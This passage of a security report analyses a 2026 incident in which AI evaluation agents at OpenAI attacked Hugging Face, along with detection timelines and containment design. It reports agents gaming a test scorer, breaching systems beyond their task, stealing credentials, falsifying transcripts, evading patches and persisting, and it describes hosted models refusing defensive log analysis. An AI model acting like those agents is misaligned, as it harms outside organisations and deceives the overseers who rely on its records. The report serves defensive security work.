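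After cutting the agents off, Hugging Face had to find out which credentials they had taken, because any it overlooked could let them back in. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found once they worked out the encoding. The company also began replacing other secrets as a precaution, which is sensible when the list of stolen ones may be incomplete.

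There were too many records to read by hand, so the investigators turned to AI. They first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work", according to the company's report, quoted in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious files for analysis, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one.

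Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ran the model on its own servers, so neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company. Part of Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes that work. The company estimates that AI did in hours what would usually take days. It advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need it, and adds that it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

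A SOC that plans to rely on a hosted model can easily test what the model will refuse by giving it the logs of an old incident. It can also ask the provider about exceptions. The outside researchers who later investigated at OpenAI faced similar blocks until the company gave them a version of its model without those blocks. They called this access crucial to their work.

### Authorized at one company, intruders at the other

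Both companies had telemetry of the agents' activity and both responded late, but for different reasons.

| | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the agents | Authorized users of the research systems | Intruders, some of them using real users' exposed credentials |
| Fate of the early alerts | On-call staff investigated and explained them | They were not severe enough to page anyone |
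| Meaning of a confirmed alert | An evaluation had behaved oddly, or a server needed repair | Somebody had broken in |
| Response after confirmation | Let the run continue on June 27, began repairing the server on July 5 and resumed the evaluations on July 7 | Cut off access, replaced credentials and rebuilt the affected machines |

At Hugging Face, nobody could explain the activity as the company's own test. Once analysts had put the signals together, deciding to contain the intruder was easy, because no colleague would lose any work. The hard part was getting a person to look at the signals, and paging someone sooner is a good remedy for that.

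The same remedy would not have helped OpenAI on June 27, because a person had already looked at the activity. Because the agents were authorized, there were two reasons to let them continue. Their activity had a plausible purpose, and stopping them meant interrupting a colleague's evaluation.

The assumption that a confirmed alert leads to containment therefore failed at OpenAI on June 27 and again when the evaluations resumed on July 7. The company had the technical means, since it began stopping every ExploitGym run within hours on July 19, but it lacked a shared understanding of what it had confirmed and who should act on it. At Hugging Face, the assumption held once somebody had confirmed the alert.

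This is one incident at a company that was testing how well its models could hack, with safeguards turned off. Few SOCs will face agents as capable and as poorly restrained. But many already receive alerts about coding agents that read stored passwords or open tunnels, and those agents nearly always have a legitimate task that explains the alert.

### What outside investigators could establish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their reasoning.

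About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. OpenAI quotes a few agents that refused, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

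Defenders therefore had little assurance that an agent that recognized a boundary would respect it. A SOC also could not have contained the attack by halting one suspicious agent, because the others could pick up its work from the board. METR found that activity fell sharply on July 12, when a large share of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators it had identified. METR doesn't know why the runs ended, but OpenAI's security staff had not yet discovered the attack, so part of the slowdown was luck for the defenders.

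METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors in the agents' work, expect that others remain, and cannot rule out that the model misled them.

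METR and OpenAI agreed that METR would not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, which is the largest gap for a SOC. The history of alerts and decisions comes from OpenAI's own account, which OpenAI says its paid advisers, including CrowdStrike, helped validate. The account is unflattering enough in places to be believable, but no independent party has published a check of it.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small tests, but OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. Even a small amount of falsification means that investigators should treat an agent's record of its own actions as a lead and check it against logs the agent could not have altered. Hugging Face did this when it matched the agents' logs with those of its own platform, as it explains in a passage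 reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

### A new adversary or ordinary failures

OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot" and the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorization. It says defenders can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or that human limits on attention and coordination will slow it down. METR's findings give this view some support. The agents pooled their work and reached results that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Some agents ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the others.

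Horatau calls the incident "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". The sandboxes were separate, but every agent could write to the same server, many used the same credential, and the server could reach the internet. He points out that browser designers have long assumed that hostile code will eventually escape its sandbox, so they have built further barriers. OpenAI put models that could find and exploit vulnerabilities into an environment with too few such barriers.

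The evidence from Hugging Face partly supports him. One stolen credential gave the agents administrator access to several clusters because someone had assigned its account to the wrong group. noze considers this error more important at that moment than all the previously unknown software flaws the agents found. The SANS Internet Storm Center recommends treating claims about dangerously powerful products as marketing until an independent party corroborates them. METR has now corroborated the scale of the agents' cooperation, but it has not established how well a better-run environment would have contained them.

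The case that containment failed for ordinary reasons is stronger. A conventional tool raised the alert on June 27, people understood most of what it meant, and they let the run continue. On July 5, what some employees already knew did not reach the people in charge. Neither failure required a new kind of adversary, and better procedures could have prevented both. OpenAI concedes some of this, writing that such agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

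The agents' novelty matters more for what happened after July 7. If 1,200 human contestants in a hacking competition had taken over the organizer's server, the organizer could have repaired it, warned them and expected most to comply. Patching the server did not deter the agents, and their successors found another way out within about a day. Neither OpenAI's view nor Horatau's is enough alone, because a SOC that adopts the first but neglects escalation would still miss an incident like the one on June 27, and a SOC that adopts the second and improves only its procedures might still restart an agent too soon.

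### Pausing unless the alert is false

OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. These alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. OpenAI is also extending monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions, and aims to cover every use in which a model has tools. It is working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, and on clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

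Under the new rule, a run stops unless somebody shows that the alert was wrong, whereas the June 27 run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Stopping is the better default when a pause costs much less than a missed incident. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 in idle computers and delayed work, and a missed compromise costs $10 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a real incident exceeds 0.5%, so a responder who is 98% sure that the activity is harmless should still pause the run.

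The rule's value depends on what counts as a false positive. The port sweep on June 27 happened, so under a strict definition the alert was true and the rule would have required a pause. But a responder who counts any alert with an innocent-sounding cause as a false positive could close it in five minutes and comply with the rule as she understood it. A safer version would let her cancel the pause only after confirming that the agent had permission for the specific act.

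OpenAI also describes the 30-minute rule in connection with the monitors that read models' reasoning, but the alerts on June 27 and July 19 came from a conventional security tool. OpenAI is developing a separate framework for deciding when security signals should trigger escalation. Until that framework and the 30-minute rule work together, an alert like the one on June 27 could still fall outside the stricter rule.

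According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had invested in such monitors before July but was not running them on these evaluations. After the incident, it used what it had learned to improve their detection of this type of behavior, then tested them on records of the same events. OpenAI has not said how often the monitors would have paged someone about harmless evaluations in the same weeks, and responders who are paged too often will learn to look for quick explanations. A page also would not have guaranteed containment, as the response on June 27 shows.

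Other companies can adopt the pause without the monitors, which need access to a model's reasoning that customers may not have. Pausing the accounts-payable agent for an afternoon would delay some payments by a day. The finance manager could agree in advance that the SOC may pause the agent without asking her, and that it stays off until somebody has checked what it did and why.

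## Do responders have time? Machine speed and human response

Pausing the accounts-payable agent helps only if somebody does it before the money is gone. SOCs assume that people have enough time between the first detectable act and serious harm to investigate and intervene. Security companies now warn that agents act at "machine speed", which would leave people too little time, but the phrase covers several things.

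### Four clocks

Time to detect runs from the start of an incident until the SOC notices it, and time to respond runs from then until the SOC has dealt with it. Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised system to another. Dwell time runs from the intruder's entry until anyone, inside or outside the organization, discovers the intruder. The thief who used Drift's token had a dwell time of 11 days at Cloudflare.

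The latest figures come from companies that sell security products or services. CrowdStrike (2026) measured breakout times for criminal groups, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on intrusions the company investigated. Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*.

| Clock | Latest figure | Vendor |
|---|---|---|
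| Breakout time | 29 minutes on average in 2025, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike |
| Time to detect an insider incident | About 7 hours on average | Trellix |
| Time to respond to an insider incident | About 8 more hours | Trellix |
| Dwell time | Median of 14 days in 2025 | Mandiant |

Criminals have become faster, and they don't need AI agents for this. In a blog post, CrowdStrike (2026) calls the 29 minutes a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. One group may break in and pass the access to another within 22 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

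Yet the median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who stayed hidden longer, often on network equipment that lacks standard telemetry. It groups insider threats with spies as attackers who value persistence over speed.

None of these measures fits an authorized agent well. An agent that already has access to the supplier database doesn't need to break out to another system to reach it. Trellix's 15-hour figure covers only incidents the respondents had found, and they attributed just 28% of those to AI or other autonomous systems, so it mostly describes incidents that people caused. It is still a useful rough guide to how long a large company takes, and 79% of the respondents said AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate.

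CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says that agents now complete whole intrusions in minutes and that the company tracked 26 such cases in 30 days (Nicole, 2026, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*). This is some evidence that very fast intrusions happen, but it doesn't show how fast a typical one is. Comparing with earlier years is also difficult because CrowdStrike's annual threat-hunting report counted only intrusions with a person at the keyboard until the August 2026 edition, which added automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

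### 17,613 actions in 108 hours

Investigators recovered enough of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to measure its speed. Hugging Face's published replay contains 17,613 actions, and noze's daily counts add up to the same total. The hourly rates below are calculated from those daily counts.

| Day (UTC) | Actions | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|
| July 9, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 175 |
| July 10 | 1,135 | 47 |
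| July 11 | 7,677 | 320 |
| July 12 | 3,892 | 162 |
| July 13, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 |

Over the whole period, the agents averaged 163 actions an hour, or 2.7 a minute, though the average would not show any short bursts. A person can type three short commands in a minute but couldn't keep that up for four and a half days. Someone who managed one action a minute would need about 37 eight-hour shifts to do the same amount.

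Many agents also shared the work. OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, according to Redwood Research. About 700 of them joined the attack, and if they had split the recovered actions equally, each would have taken about 25.

At the average rate, a company that takes 15 hours to detect and respond allows about 2,450 actions, while one that takes an hour allows about 160. At the July 11 rate, the figures are 4,800 and 320.

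These counts are a poor measure of damage, though. "Most actions went nowhere", according to the company's report, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* counts only 56 actions that took data out, about 0.3% of the total. The agents spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

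Their progress is a better guide to how much time defenders had. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reports that getting from the first foothold to full control of a server took 4 hours 53 minutes. Hatagale reports that getting from running code on one machine to administrator rights on several clusters took about 13 hours. The two counts apparently start at different moments, because subtracting each duration from the time noze gives for the corresponding event puts the starts about five hours apart.

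A SOC with Trellix's averages, counting from the same starting points, would have noticed the intrusion two hours after the agents took control of a server and finished responding two hours after they took control of the clusters. A SOC that detected and contained the intrusion within an hour could have prevented both takeovers. Human responders could therefore have acted in time despite the attack's "machine speed", but not if their response took until the next morning.

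Hatagale suggests replaying the attack against a company's defenses and recording at which action each control fires. This is a good way to compare rules because it shows how much of the attack each would let through. It works less well for an authorized agent, which has less to search for. The accounts-payable agent needs only one action to change a supplier's bank details.

### How fast two other intrusions were

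In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations. The attackers breached a few of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, performing several operations a second at its peak. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as using stolen credentials to reach further systems.

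Even so, each stage took hours. In Anthropic's example of finding and exploiting a weakness, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In its example of extracting data from a database, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. Claude also reported stolen credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

The attackers gained at least as much from working on many victims at once. Someone who spends 20 minutes supervising each six-hour job could in principle run 18 jobs in parallel. Each victim's SOC would still have hours to respond.

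*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes a faster case, which the security company Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026. An intruder entered through a flaw in an exposed data-analysis tool and stole cloud credentials.

| Time (UTC) | What the intruder did |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Connected to the exposed tool |
| 18:24:14 | Began collecting credentials |
| 19:26:31 | First used a stolen cloud credential |
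| 19:30:30 | Logged in to an internal server with a key fetched from the cloud |
| 19:32:23 | Copied several database tables in the last of eight sessions |

Clark writes that the attack took less than an hour, but his timestamps span about 69 minutes. The intruder first used a stolen credential in the cloud 62 minutes after starting to steal them. A SOC that noticed the theft would have had about an hour to replace the credentials, compared with less than six minutes if it noticed only the first use in the cloud.

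Clark attributes the later stages to an AI agent because of how the attacker wrote and adapted its commands. For example, it left itself a planning note and guessed the name of a database table. Clark says sophisticated scripts are also fast, so speed alone would not prove that an agent was responsible. But he argues that no person could have left such a note while sending commands so quickly from six addresses.

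Both groups of attackers were outsiders who had to find credentials and work out what they gave access to. An authorized agent may start with the working database access that Sysdig's intruder had at 19:30. Defenders would then lose the earlier hour, which gave them their best chance.

### Rate, parallel work and endurance

An attacker can be "fast" by acting at a high rate, by trying many things at once, or by never resting. Each kind of speed defeats different detection rules and makes others more useful.

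| Kind of speed | What it defeats | What can reveal or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| High rate of action | Responses that wait for a person | Rate limits and alerts on volume |
| Many attempts in parallel | Thresholds for each address or session | Thresholds for each credential or target |
| Work without rest | Rules that link events only within a short window | Totals over days, and an employee's account that is active around the clock |

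CrowdStrike (2026) observed nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes from a campaign that hijacked access to AI models, the clearest example of a high rate. That is about 37,000 times the average rate at Hugging Face. No analyst could react in time, but the campaign would have reached a limit of 1,000 requests a minute within the first second. High volume can also expose agents by accident. According to OpenAI, heavy agent activity made its package server unavailable on July 4, and the resulting alert led responders to the compromise.

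Sysdig's intruder worked in parallel, making 12 requests to the cloud in 22 seconds from 11 addresses, so no address made more than two. A rule that fires after five requests from one address would not have fired, but a rule based on requests per credential would have counted all 12. The use of one credential from 11 addresses within seconds is also suspicious, unless the company's own agents are similarly spread over rented servers.

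An attacker's endurance is easy to overlook because each hour of a long attack may look quiet. Many SIEM rules link two events only if they happen close together. In Sysdig's case, a one-hour window that opened when the credential theft began would have closed about two minutes before the intruder first used a credential in the cloud. A short window therefore misses events spaced further apart, whether the attacker is a machine or a patient person.

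The SOC could mark a credential as exposed when a program reads it unexpectedly, and keep the mark until somebody replaces the credential. Any later use would then raise an alert, however long the thief waited. This would be better than lengthening every window, because a rule that waits a day instead of ten minutes will link about 144 times as many unrelated events by chance.

Persistence can also expose an attacker. Anthropic writes that the espionage campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered its detection. As the model's provider, Anthropic could see activity across many organizations, which no single victim could.

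### When honest agents are just as fast

The SANS Internet Storm Center advises defenders to look for machine identities "behaving like a very fast, very tireless human". Hatagale recommends alerts on rates of action that no person could sustain. Both suggestions suit a company whose agents are few or confined to known accounts, but at a company with hundreds of agents, the normal activity of all of them fits both patterns.

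Suppose half of all hijacked sessions exceed 60 actions a minute. If only one in 1,000 honest employee sessions does, the likelihood ratio is 500, and exceeding that rate is strong evidence of hijacking. If half of honest agent sessions also exceed it, the ratio is 1, and the analyst can't use the rate to identify hijacked agents. Giving agents their own accounts at least preserves the signal for employees, because the SOC doesn't have to tolerate machine speed on employee accounts.

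A rate limit remains useful because it restricts an agent even when no one knows the agent's intentions. If the company allows each agent five supplier records a minute, a thief with the agent's token needs 16 hours 40 minutes to copy 5,000 records. That is longer than Trellix's 15 hours, so an average SOC could interrupt him if the first few reads raised an alert.

The limit would barely affect the narrow agent that reads 400 records a day, since it could still finish in 80 minutes. The general-purpose agent would take nearly 22 hours to read the 6,500 records it needs for a day of reconciling accounts. The company could raise the limit for that task, but a thief who waited for such a day would benefit from the higher limit too.

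Rate limits don't prevent the redirected payment or the split invoice, because each takes only one or two more actions than honest work and the agent can perform them as slowly as a clerk would.

### Automatic containment

A company that can't slow its agents enough can let software respond to alerts. In automatic containment, when a rule fires, the SIEM sends commands that the SOC has prepared. The login service may cancel an account's sessions, EDR may end a program or cut a computer off from the network, and the platform that runs an agent may halt it. An analyst reviews the decision afterwards and restores access if the alert was false. This avoids the wait for a person, but nobody judges whether to act before the commands are sent.

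Pogorelec reports that Trellix's security chief, David Soto, wants SOCs to use agents to respond "at the speed of the threat". AI can speed up parts of the work, but Hugging Face already had a language model triaging its alerts in July and still lost time because the system did not page anyone. Faster triage would not have prevented the delay unless the company had also allowed the software to act.

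The cost of wrongly halting an agent depends on what the agent does. Suppose a company runs 200 agents every day and wrongly halts an agent once per 1,000 days of agent work, or 73 times a year. It also has one real incident a year, and halting the agent responsible immediately instead of after 15 hours saves $250,000. Automatic halting then pays for itself if a wrong halt costs less than about $3,400. Wrongly halting an agent that summarizes reports would probably cost less than that, but halting one that runs a customer service line or is halfway through updating a database might cost more.

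In this example, only one halt in 74 is correct, so the agents' owners will soon ask for exceptions. An attacker could also trigger halts. If suspicious text in an invoice is enough to stop the accounts-payable agent, anyone who can email the company an invoice can stop its payments.

A narrower response is less disruptive. The payment system could automatically hold only payments to recently changed bank accounts and let the agent continue with the rest. A wrong decision would then delay one supplier's payment instead of everyone's.

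### Why disabling an account may not be enough

Automatically disabling the agent's account may not stop the agent, because many services accept any unexpired token with a valid signature without checking with the login service that the account is still active. If the agent received a one-hour token just before the SOC disabled its account, the token could work for nearly the whole hour. At the Hugging Face average, the agent could take about 160 more actions in that time.

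The agent's program also keeps running and can use any other credential it has found. At Hugging Face, one stored secret that the agents read contained 136 keys, according to Hatagale. The agents also obtained a signing key, which let them create valid tokens. Disabling individual accounts does not stop these tokens from working, so the company has to replace the signing key. noze adds that the agents had built a group of self-restarting programs on eleven servers.

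Disabling an agent does not stop work it has already handed over. If the SOC disables the accounts-payable agent at 14:30, the payment it redirected at 14:02 stays in the afternoon batch, and the finance employee will release it unless somebody tells her not to.

Responders can halt an authorized agent itself, an advantage they lack against an outsider, because their company controls the agent's platform or has a contract with whoever does. By contrast, Hugging Face could only cut off access for models that were running at OpenAI. After halting its own agent, a SOC should cancel the agent's tokens, replace every key the agent could have read and hold its unfinished work. If a thief is using a stolen token, halting the agent won't stop the thief, so canceling the token is urgent.

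There are few measurements of how well automatic containment works against agents. At Hugging Face, people cut off the agents, Anthropic banned accounts over ten days as it identified them, and Clark describes no attempt to stop the intruder he observed. Ghifiardi's decoy experiment included an automatic 15-minute block, which also blocked an honest agent that had used the fake key. The experiment was too small to estimate how often agents would be wrongly shut down at a company.

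Measured human response times can be short enough for some attacks. The water organization in CISA's August 2026 assessment took at most 20 minutes to isolate each infected computer. At the average rate in the Hugging Face case, 20 minutes allows about 54 actions, most of which would probably fail. In Sysdig's case, a 20-minute response would have been fast enough if it had started at the credential theft, but too slow if it had started when the attacker first used a stolen credential in the cloud.

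The company can give responders more time to stop the redirected payment by delaying it. If the agent drafts the payment at 10:00 and finance releases the batch at 16:00, the SOC has six hours, which is less than Trellix's average. If the payment system holds any payment to a changed account until 16:00 the next day, the SOC has 30 hours. The assumption that responders have time can therefore still hold for actions a company can delay or reverse. It fails for a fast copy of the supplier database, because nobody can recall the data once it has left.
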